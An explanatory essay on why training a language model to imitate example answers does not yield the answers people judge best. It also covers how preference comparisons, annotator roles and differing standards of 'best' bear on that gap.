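# Why one good answer is not the best answer by human judgement, and how preference comparison is meant to close the gap

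## What does a model learn from an example answer, and what from a comparison?

Preference alignment trains a language model on people's choices between answers to the same prompt. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Both stages depend on paid annotators, who write the example answers for SFT and choose between two answers for preference alignment. The model itself often wrote both of the answers being compared.

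Preference comparisons may improve a model even when its developer already has thousands of good example answers. This is not obvious, because a model that copies those answers faithfully should give good answers too. To see where that reasoning can fail, we need to know how training on examples and training on comparisons each change the model.

### A model that continues text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the answer as a whole. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

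$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So a model does not hold one answer to a prompt. It holds a distribution over every possible answer, from excellent to garbled, with probabilities that sum to one. When a user sends the prompt, the software draws one answer from that distribution, token by token. Any further training comes down to moving probability from some answers to others.

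Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, sets these probabilities from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. For each passage, the procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. This makes the model very good at continuing documents. However, the procedure does not favour continuations that answer a question, and on a web page the text after a question may well be another question.

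Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, the large model OpenAI was selling to developers in early 2022, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases instead of an explanation. In the example OpenAI published, GPT-3 wrote four more requests, including one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old and one to explain evolution. This is a sensible guess at how a list of writing exercises continues, but it is useless as an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced such failures partly to the training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what the user wants. Making the model larger does not by itself solve the problem, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT,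 OpenAI's retrained version of GPT-3.

### What SFT does with a demonstration

A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer for the model to imitate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them write such answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves. The contractors had to work out what the person behind each prompt wanted, and skipped the prompt if they could not tell.

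SFT then raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

with one term for each of the $N$ demonstrations. In words: take the probability that the model currently gives to each demonstrated answer, take its logarithm, add up the logarithms and flip the sign. (*Value Drifts* (2025) has an average where this formula has a sum, which makes no difference to which parameters come out best.) The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every demonstrated answer a probability of one.

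Suppose a demonstrated answer is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole answer has a probability of 0.01, and its loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 4.6. A few training steps might raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25, which would give the answer a probability of 0.06 and a loss of about 2.8. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, except that the text is a curated answer and the prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss.

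*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as close to imitation learning, the older practice of training machines to copy an expert's behaviour. The resulting model's responses should resemble the expert's. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models after pretraining, the output takes on the format and phrasing of the examples and the general shape of a good answer after a few thousand examples. For instance, after training on enough requests followed by explanations, GPT-3 will stop replying to requests with more requests.

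But the formula has no term for quality, so if an annotator writes a mediocre answer, the loss pulls the model towards it as hard as towards a brilliant one. Answers that nobody demonstrated do not appear in the formula. They lose probability as a group, because the total has to stay at one, but the loss is the same whether that probability comes from an excellent alternative or a page of gibberish.

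### What a preference pair adds

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the one the annotator preferred. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, writes the label as $y_w \succ_x y_l$, where the subscript $x$ means that the order holds for that prompt and may not hold for another. The book describes the move from SFT to preferences as a change in the unit of supervision, from a curated answer to a ranking of candidates. The reason it gives is that what people want from an answer depends on context and is often hard to write down as a single target text.

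*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces learning from choices to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first used the modern version on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries, and later on general instructions. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a single ranking produces many labels. Most of the answers came from models that had already gone through SFT, so the pairs mostly concern things the model already does, whereas demonstrations show it what people write.

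Take the prompt "Explain gradient descent in two sentences." Gradient descent is the standard way of fitting a model to data, and every training stage here uses it. It changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Suppose one correct answer explains the idea in two sentences, as the prompt asks, and another correct answer takes a page to derive the method from first principles. The two kinds of record would look like this.

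| | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Explain gradient descent in two sentences." | "Explain gradient descent in two sentences." |
| Answers | The two-sentence explanation | The two-sentence explanation and the page-long one |
| Label | None | The two-sentence explanation wins |
| What the annotator vouches for | This answer is worth imitating | For this prompt, the short answer is better than the long one |
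| What stays open | Why it is good; whether a better answer exists; whether other people would agree | Why it won, and by how much; whether either answer is good; whether other people would agree |

From the demonstration, the model learns to make those two sentences more probable after that prompt. The user cares about their length, but the loss treats length no differently from the choice of metaphor or the absence of equations. SFT may well teach a model to respect length limits if it trains on many demonstrations with different limits, but it never shows the model an answer that breaks one.

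The pair marks a specific, plausible, correct answer as the worse of the two for this request, but it doesn't show why. An annotator might have preferred the other answer because it is shorter, has no equations, or is easier to read. A second pair, in which both answers are two sentences long and only one contains an equation, would help separate these explanations.

The label records which answer the annotator preferred, not whether either answer is good on its own. The losing page is correct throughout, and without the two-sentence limit in the prompt, a student who wants to know why the method works might prefer it. The winning answer can also be bad. Suppose the short answer claimed that gradient descent increases the error, and the long one described a different algorithm. An annotator required to choose would still pick one, and the record would look the same as a choice between two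 excellent answers. The model couldn't learn from that record that it should have written a third answer.

The label also depends on what the developer told the annotators to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one answer complies with a risky request and the other declines it, the pair could get opposite labels under the two sets of instructions, and a reader could not tell from the label alone which set applied.

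If a developer discards the rejected answer in each pair and trains only on the preferred one, the preferred answer serves as a demonstration that an annotator chose instead of writing. Training on it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) again. The distinctive information in preference data is therefore the contrast between the two answers.

### The usual order of training

Developers normally run pretraining first, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference alignment. InstructGPT was trained in this order, and its developers noted that the last stage can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training again.

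Doing SFT before preference training is a convention with good practical reasons. Annotators need answers to compare, and a model fresh from pretraining would often produce two continuations that are not answers. Choosing between them would reveal little about what makes a good explanation. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar problem with a search agent, a model that looks things up with software tools. The agent needed some SFT before its attempts were well-formed enough to grade in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its own attempts. The model produced by SFT is also commonly used as the reference model, a fixed model that preference training keeps the new model close to.

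Two methods of preference alignment are common in the literature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, so that it gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to score well without drifting too far from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

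Neither SFT nor preference alignment gives a model much new knowledge. For InstructGPT, the two together used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI suggested thinking of them as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts. On that view, GPT-3 could often already produce a better answer to the moon-landing request, but with low probability, and the later stages had to find that answer and make it more likely.

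### When copying might fall short

There is some evidence from InstructGPT that, even within SFT, the model that best predicts what annotators would write may not be the one whose answers people like best. Ouyang and colleagues measured how well the model predicted annotators' answers by tracking its loss on demonstrations held out of training. By this measure, the model began to overfit after one pass through the training data. They ran 16 passes anyway, because further passes improved people's ratings of the answers. This is one observation on one family of models and shouldn't be given too much weight, but it does show that a developer who wants answers people prefer cannot judge progress by the SFT loss alone.

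*What Broke & Why* concludes that a model can learn by imitation anything that someone can demonstrate, but nothing that people can only judge, and that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best equal that demonstrator. The second claim is too strong as a strict law. A model that learns from forty writers can pick up what they have in common and drop their individual slips, so its typical answer may be better than the typical writer's. The first claim is harder to dismiss. If no annotator can write the better answer, though many would recognise it, more demonstrations from the same annotators are unlikely to contain it.

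At the other extreme, suppose every demonstration is the answer people would judge best, the demonstrations cover whatever users ask, and the model reproduces them perfectly. Comparisons would then add nothing. In practice, demonstrations come from a few dozen people answering a few thousand prompts, and models copy them imperfectly. Somewhere between the two extremes, imitating good answers stops being enough to produce the answer people would judge best, and the case for collecting comparisons depends on where that happens.

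## Why does one good answer not show a model what makes an answer good?

Suppose a user writes, "I have a job interview tomorrow and I can't sleep. What should I do?" An annotator suggests writing tomorrow's worries on paper, then reading something dull in another room until the user feels sleepy. The annotator adds that one bad night rarely ruins an interview, recommends no medicine, and links to a health service's page on insomnia. This is a good demonstration, but it might be good because it is short, friendly, cautious or well sourced, or some combination of these.

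For this prompt it doesn't matter which, because the one answer meets all four standards. It matters when the next user asks whether it's safe to take a second sleeping tablet. The shortest answer is yes or no, while a cautious answer asks what the tablet is and sends the user to a pharmacist. The interview answer doesn't show a model how to trade brevity against caution, because the annotator never had to give up either.

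The SFT loss does not show which features make an answer good either, because it treats every feature of a demonstration alike. More demonstrations can help. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, SFT can teach a style well if the demonstrations use it consistently.

If a thousand answers vary in length and friendliness but are all cautious, the model will probably learn caution. But it will also learn anything else the answers share, including annotators' habits that no user cares about, such as opening every answer with "Great question".

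### Serious errors and trivial ones

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, first on summaries that people had written and then on people's choices between summaries. They gave three reasons why imitating human text can differ from producing what people judge to be good. The training loss does not account for how serious an error is, and it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. The model's output can also get worse when it has to continue its own text.

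The training loss does not account for how serious an error would be. Suppose the demonstration is "Your interview is on Tuesday, so leave your notes on the sofa tonight." The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Thursday" 0.4, and later gives "sofa" 0.6 and "couch" 0.4. A user told "Thursday" would miss the interview, while "couch" would do no harm. Yet "Tuesday" and "sofa" each contribute $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ to the loss, and raising either probability to 0.9 lowers the loss by the same 0.41.

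A perfect model would still get the day right. The user's message determines which day it is, so enough training could bring the probability of "Tuesday" close to one, which it could not do for a free choice between synonyms. But real models have limited capacity and data, and the loss does not prioritize learning to get days of the week right over learning to predict words for furniture.

A developer could try to correct this by treating some tokens as more important than others. *T-SHIRT* (2025) takes a step in that direction. It reports that instruction tuning (SFT on requests and answers) significantly changes a model's output on only a small subset of an answer's tokens, and it proposes selecting training examples partly by how informative their individual tokens are. This may well make training more efficient, but a token that is informative for training is not necessarily one where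 an error would hurt the reader. Someone still has to supply information about which errors would.

### A faithful copy includes the poor answers

Suppose many annotators answer the interview question. Sixty percent give generic sleep tips (A), such as avoiding coffee after lunch, which is little use at midnight. Thirty percent write a long essay on the science of sleep (B). Ten percent give two useful steps and some reassurance (C). When people judge the three side by side, they like C best.

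Treat each kind of answer as a single text, to keep the sums short. Write $p_i$ for the share of annotators who wrote answer $i$ and $q_i$ for the probability the model gives it. The expected loss on a demonstration is then

$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on how varied the annotators' answers are, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the 60/30/10 split exactly.

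| Model | A | B | C | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Gives mostly generic tips | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.05 |
| Gives mostly the answer judges like best | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.09 |
| Always gives the answer judges like best | 0% | 0% | 100% | Infinite |

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The 2.09 in the third row comes from $0.6 \times 2.30 + 0.3 \times 2.30 + 0.1 \times 0.22$. Most of it comes from giving only 10% probability to A, the answer most annotators wrote. The last model would please the judges every time, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to answers that occur in the data.

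The calculation doesn't use the judges' opinion, so if they changed their minds and preferred the essay, every number in the table would stay the same.

Using a larger model and more data would fix the confusion between Tuesday and Thursday, but not this problem. The model would match the 60/30/10 split more closely, so it would still give the best answer only about one time in ten. In practice, a developer usually has one demonstration per prompt, so the mixture is spread over many similar prompts, but the pull towards the average annotator is the same.

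### Continuing its own text

During SFT, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues text that it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake, the text it must continue is of a kind that was rare or absent in training, so its next prediction may be worse.

Suppose the model begins its reply to the sleepless user with "Here are three things you can do", although it gives a high probability to only two useful steps. No annotator with two steps in mind would have written that opening, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from it. The model will probably add a poor third step.

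Even rare slips add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being a slip, a 40-token summary has a 67% chance of containing none, but a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance. This calculation is simplified, because slips are not independent and a model can often recover from one, but it shows why Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to be particularly important for long outputs. They cited earlier work for this cause, and their experiments do not separate its effect from the effects of the other two.

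Drift is also the one cause that has little to do with human judgement. It arises because the model trains only on text that people wrote, so any training on the model's own output could reduce it, whether people or a program score that output.

### When the reference answer is poor

In the cases so far, at least one annotator wrote the answer that judges prefer, but sometimes none does. Summarisation researchers often use the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs news articles with short reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate these summaries on a seven-point scale, along with the simplest alternative, the first three sentences of the article.

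The first three sentences averaged 6.23, against 5.54 for the reference summaries. Length explains part of the gap, since the first three sentences were about 50% longer and longer summaries cover more. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated a score of 5.68, still slightly above the references.

The researchers then checked whether the annotators had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 comparisons, annotators had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, and in 7 they had rated the reference at least three points higher. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because the references were originally "highlights" on the news sites, often written for someone who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable.

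A model that imitated these references perfectly would therefore do no better than a rule that copies three sentences. SFT on the 10 references that include outside information would also make the model more likely to add claims that the article does not support.

The same fault affects any score that measures how closely an answer matches a reference. ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. BLEU does something similar for translations. Suppose the reference is "The meeting moved from Monday to Friday." The summary "The meeting moved from Friday to Monday" is wrong, but it contains all seven of the reference's words and half of its pairs of neighbouring words. A correct summary, "They postponed it until Friday", shares only one word with the reference.

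So overlap shares two defects with the SFT loss. It does not distinguish serious differences from trivial ones, and it treats the reference as the best possible answer. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which used the same Reddit data with a different training method, points out that overlap scores cannot measure improvement beyond the reference. In its experiments, training on preferences raised the share of summaries that a model of human preferences ranked above the references from 45% to 86%, while the ROUGE score for single words fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.5.

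Stiennon and colleagues found that when two summaries came from an SFT model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one annotators preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. These comparisons were hard, and annotators agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, but the larger reward model still matched their preferences 62% of the time. The probability that an SFT model gave to each summary predicted preferences on these pairs no better than ROUGE did, and using a larger SFT model did not reliably help.

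### More demonstrations per prompt, or a lower temperature

One way to keep using demonstrations is to collect several answers to each prompt. This reduces the effect of a single poor answer and helps separate what good answers share from what one writer happened to do. If ten annotators answer the interview question and all of them avoid recommending medicine, that is some evidence that caution matters.

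But ten demonstrations come without a ranking. In the interview example, they would typically be six sets of tips, three essays and one answer of the kind judges prefer, and SFT on them would train the model towards the same 60/30/10 split. Some methods try to infer a reward from demonstrations, but they must make an assumption about how well the annotators' writing reflects what people want.

Another option is to keep the training the same and change how the software draws an answer. Most systems have a setting called temperature, $T$. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below one makes likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

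Sampling at a low temperature often improves the output. For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that very low temperatures gave the best results, and they used a temperature of zero for all models in their final evaluations. Unlikely tokens are often mistakes, so choosing fewer of them also gives the model fewer mistakes to build on. On the news articles, a T5 model trained on the poor references scored 5.92 when it produced high-probability text, well above the references' 5.54, although it copied heavily from the articles. A model trained by imitation can therefore do better than its average demonstration.

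Lowering the temperature makes the model more like the majority of its annotators, so it fails when the most common answer is not the best one. In the interview example, if we treat whole answers as single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 changes the 60/30/10 split to about 78/20/2. The answer judges like best falls from 10% of responses to about 2%, and at a temperature of zero it disappears.

Beam search, which keeps several partial answers while searching for the most probable complete one, has the same limitation. Stiennon and colleagues warned that it can also produce repetitive text.

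### Choosing better demonstrations

The most serious reply is that a developer can throw out the poor demonstrations. If only the answers of kind C are kept, the shares become 0/0/100, and a model that copies them faithfully gives the best answer every time. The objection about covering poor answers then no longer applies.

The strongest claim for this approach came from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. The researchers took 750 demonstrations from online forums and wrote or selected the other 250 by hand. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The model also tended to beat the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

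"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues for the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the forum answers used for training by quality and style raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as much data produced no measurable improvement.

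That is a good result for imitation, but it does not show that imitation beats preference training. DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different pretrained models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF. GPT-4's answer was also better than LIMA's in 57% of cases.

Human judgement went into LIMA at several points. For the forum site Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from users' votes. They dropped answers that were under 1,200 characters or written in the first person. During training, the loss on held-out forum answers got worse while the quality of the model's output improved, as OpenAI had seen with InstructGPT, so the researchers chose by hand which stage of the training run to keep. LIMA discarded the losing answers before training, but people had already compared answers to find the winners.

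Later work is mixed on how much LIMA's careful choice of examples mattered. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared the LIMA examples with the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They trained models under 16 combinations of ordinary training settings, with GPT-4o as the judge. Which dataset looked better depended on the settings, and under the best settings they found, the longest answers were arguably ahead. A judge that favours long answers could explain some of this, but the result still casts some doubt on the view that careful human selection explains LIMA's success.

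The hypothesis about pretraining has held up better. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked how long a program has to be to adapt a pretrained model to a task, counting any data or extra parameters it contains. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With about 151 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A small amount of information therefore produced most of the improvement, but they suspect that correcting the remaining errors would take considerably more.

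This supports the idea that the good interview answer is already somewhere in the pretrained model, but we still need a way to pick it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a definition in which every task has a scoring function, and their experiments used mathematics, translation and instructions that a program can check. Nobody has written such a function for answers to the sleepless user, and a demonstration doesn't supply one.

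Small, carefully chosen datasets do keep producing striking results. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on a test of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), compared with 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from a coding dataset. The two datasets also cover different material, so curation may not explain the whole difference.

Selection is harder at the scale of deployed models. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that such models often train on hundreds of thousands to millions of demonstrations, too many to choose by hand. They tested automatic methods on a pool of 5.8 million. When each method picked 10,000 demonstrations, several did worse than random selection. The best averaged 50.5 over seven tests, against about 41 for random selection. It picked demonstrations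 that resembled a small set of examples from the relevant test, so somebody had already specified what the model should be good at.

*SLiC-HF* measures more directly how much selecting good answers helps when the standard is human preference. Its SFT model beat the reference summaries 45% of the time, as judged by a model of human preferences. Further SFT on the answers people had preferred raised this to 52%. Training on the best of eight newly generated summaries for each post, as chosen by the preference model, raised it to 65%. Training on the contrast between better and worse answers did much better, at 86%. All the improved models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, so some of each gain may reflect length.

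Careful selection also leaves the ambiguity of the interview answer. If a thousand excellent answers are all short, friendly, cautious and well sourced, they don't show which of these qualities matters most. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to mathematics questions, even though a significant number were wrong. That model had learned from its examples how a good answer reads, but not that correctness matters more in mathematics.

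Even "better demonstrations" can mean several things. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that models trained on a selected tenth of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation, but different ways of selecting improved different abilities. One popular method scores a demonstration by how little the prompt helps a model predict the answer. In results from Ivison and colleagues, this method raised the score on a test of general chat from 29.0 with random selection to 44.6, but lowered the score on a test of questions about a given passage from 78.0 to 46.6. A developer who selects demonstrations this way is favoring chat over reading, perhaps without noticing.

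## What can "the best answer by human judgement" mean?

Developers who collect preference pairs usually say they want the model to give the answer that people judge best. Two developers with that aim could still train quite different models, because they might disagree about whether people's judgement can be wrong, whose judgement counts, which of a person's wishes matter, and which other answers the best one must be better than.

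### Can the judges be wrong?

Suppose a user wants a poem for her grandmother's eightieth birthday. The model writes two, and the grandmother loves the one that rhymes. A critic might find it trite, but the grandmother can hardly be wrong about which poem is better, because her liking it is most of what makes it better.

Now suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a toddler, and one answer recommends an overdose because of a misplaced decimal point. The dose would still be wrong even if every annotator preferred that answer because it was easier to read. Here people's judgement is only evidence of whether the answer is correct, and one pharmacist's judgement is better evidence than a hundred laypeople's.

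Many answers have qualities of both kinds. In the Reddit experiments, the post either supported a statement in a summary or did not, but Stiennon and colleagues called the trade-off between a summary's length and its coverage an arbitrary decision. An annotator's label doesn't show whether they mistakenly favoured a summary because of an invented detail or legitimately preferred the longer of two accurate summaries.

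*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can act as an extension of the developer, making the choices the developer would make with more time, in which case the developer can overrule them at will. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, in which case it would be irrational to ignore them. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature, and settle a matter because of who they are rather than what they know. The role affects how a developer should run the annotation process.

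| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | People likely to choose as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Noise |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Somebody is wrong |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
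| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Authority is the hardest of these to establish. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has none, and that even a representative group has it only if the developer agrees to be bound by the group's choices. A developer can agree to this, much as governments set up independent agencies. But if the developer keeps the right to discard inconvenient labels, the annotators are only advisers.

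Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing a role for each. For a summary, a developer could have careful readers check the facts against the post and let a sample of ordinary readers decide how long it should be.

### Whose judgement counts?

The best answer by human judgement can depend on whose judgement counts. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter demanding that her landlord repair the boiler, and the model writes a forceful letter and a polite one. An annotator prefers the forceful letter because it reads better. A housing lawyer prefers the polite one because only that letter sets the deadline the law requires. The tenant also prefers the polite one, but because she hopes to renew her lease. If the public's view counts, the public includes landlords, who might object to both letters.

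In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, human judgement meant the researchers' own. They wanted to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to somebody who could read only the summary. They hired annotators because they had limited time to make comparisons themselves.

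In an earlier project, annotators liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their annotators to agree with them and monitored agreement throughout. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

In Coyne's terms, these annotators were an extension of the researchers. The agreement rate shows that the training worked, but not that a typical Reddit reader would have chosen the same summaries. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries, but they did not judge the results.

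For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", they traced the influences on the model:

- The annotators, who supplied the demonstrations and the choices, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.
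- The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases.
- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and so largely decided which tasks the model practised.
- For most of the project, OpenAI took those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the customers leaned towards the company's own networks.

These groups can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. The annotators also did not see the context in which a prompt would be used, so in the boiler example they would not have known about the tenant's lease.

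The researchers tested whether the results depended on the particular annotators. They hired a second set of contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first set did. They also trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the annotators. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose comparisons they were trained on. So the models had learned more than individual annotators' quirks. But the new contractors came from the same hiring services, so the tests are little evidence of what customers or the public would prefer.

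Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that annotators, researchers or customers were the right people to judge answers. They also thought it was impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

Different parts of one answer may need different judges. In the tenant's letter, the lawyer's judgement is good evidence about the legal deadline, while the tone is largely up to the tenant. If one annotator makes a single overall choice, neither the lawyer nor the tenant decides the part they are best placed to judge.

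### Which of a person's wishes counts?

Even if only the user counts, her words, habits and interests can favour different answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things a developer could align a system with. Suppose a student writes at 10 p.m., "Write my 1,000-word essay on the causes of the First World War. It's due at midnight."

| Target | What the system does | A fitting reply to the student |
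|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Any 1,000-word essay on the subject |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | An essay on the exact question her teacher set, at her level |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | A finished essay, because she has always ignored outlines |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | An outline to write up herself, because the exam, which she has forgotten, covers the same topic |
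| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Advice to ask for an extension and get some sleep |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Help with understanding the subject, but no essay to pass off as her own |

Following a person's instructions literally can go badly wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Following the person's intentions avoids this, but those intentions can be misinformed or harmful.

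Revealed preferences are practical because a system can observe behaviour, but Gabriel points out that the same behaviour fits many different wishes. The student may ignore outlines because she finds them useless, or because she always starts too late to use one. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

He has moral objections too. People choose things that harm them, and some want to harm or control others. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want less than they deserve.

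Using informed preferences as the standard avoids mistakes that come from ignorance, but someone has to work out what the student would want if she knew more. She might know everything relevant and still want to cheat.

A system that served a student's interests would not help her harm herself, and people broadly agree that health, education and security are good for a person. But if handing in an essay written by the system would save her scholarship, cheating might be in her interest and still be unfair to her classmates.

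Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles that leave room for the user's wishes within limits. This raises the questions of which principles to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. That is a serious problem for preference data, because an annotator told only to pick the answer that does what it morally ought to do would have to rely on their own moral views.

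An annotator's label does not fit neatly into any of the six categories. It is usually one person's opinion of a reply to a stranger's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to follow the user's intentions, including unstated ones such as wanting a truthful answer, but their main measure was which answer annotators preferred. They acknowledged that an annotator who sees only the prompt may misread what the user wanted.

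Clicks come from users, so they are closer to revealed preferences, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click a link without benefiting from it or acting on their values. A developer could call either clicks or annotators' choices "human preferences", even though the student would probably click on the finished essay and an annotator instructed to discourage cheating would choose the outline.

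### A rank or an amount, and among which answers?

Suppose one version of a model gives the right dose for the toddler but writes a clumsy birthday poem, while another gets the dose wrong but writes a charming poem. Each wins one comparison, so the labels count them as equal, although almost everyone would prefer the version that gets the dose right.

Let $d > 0$ be how much better the right dose is than the wrong one, and $s > 0$ how much better the charming poem is than the clumsy one. If the two prompts are equally common, the first model is better overall when $d > s$. The labels show only that $d$ and $s$ are both positive.

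Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove more generally that no algorithm that relies only on such ordinal comparisons, which rank answers without showing how much better one is than another, can systematically find the model people would most prefer. To measure the size of these differences, they collected 25,000 judgements based on how much people would pay. Models trained with this information did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained on rankings alone.

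Money gives the judgements a common unit, but how much people offer also depends on how much they have. A rich person may offer more for a better poem than a poor person can offer for correct medical advice, so comparing amounts between people needs a further assumption.

The number of people who agree on a preference doesn't reliably show how important it is either. Almost everyone might prefer a poem without a spelling mistake, while only a small majority notices the wrong dose in a medical answer.

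A reward model's scores do not fix this by themselves. Ouyang and colleagues noted that adding the same number to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. They chose the zero point so that the annotators' demonstrations scored zero on average. A positive score therefore means that an answer scored higher than the average demonstration, and how reassuring that is depends on how good the demonstrations are.

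"Best" also depends on which answers are compared. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ possible texts of 48 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to compare, so annotators see only a handful. If every reply to the student in that handful were a finished essay, a finished essay would win, even if every annotator would have preferred an outline. A reward model can score answers that nobody ranked, but its scores are predictions of what people would choose.

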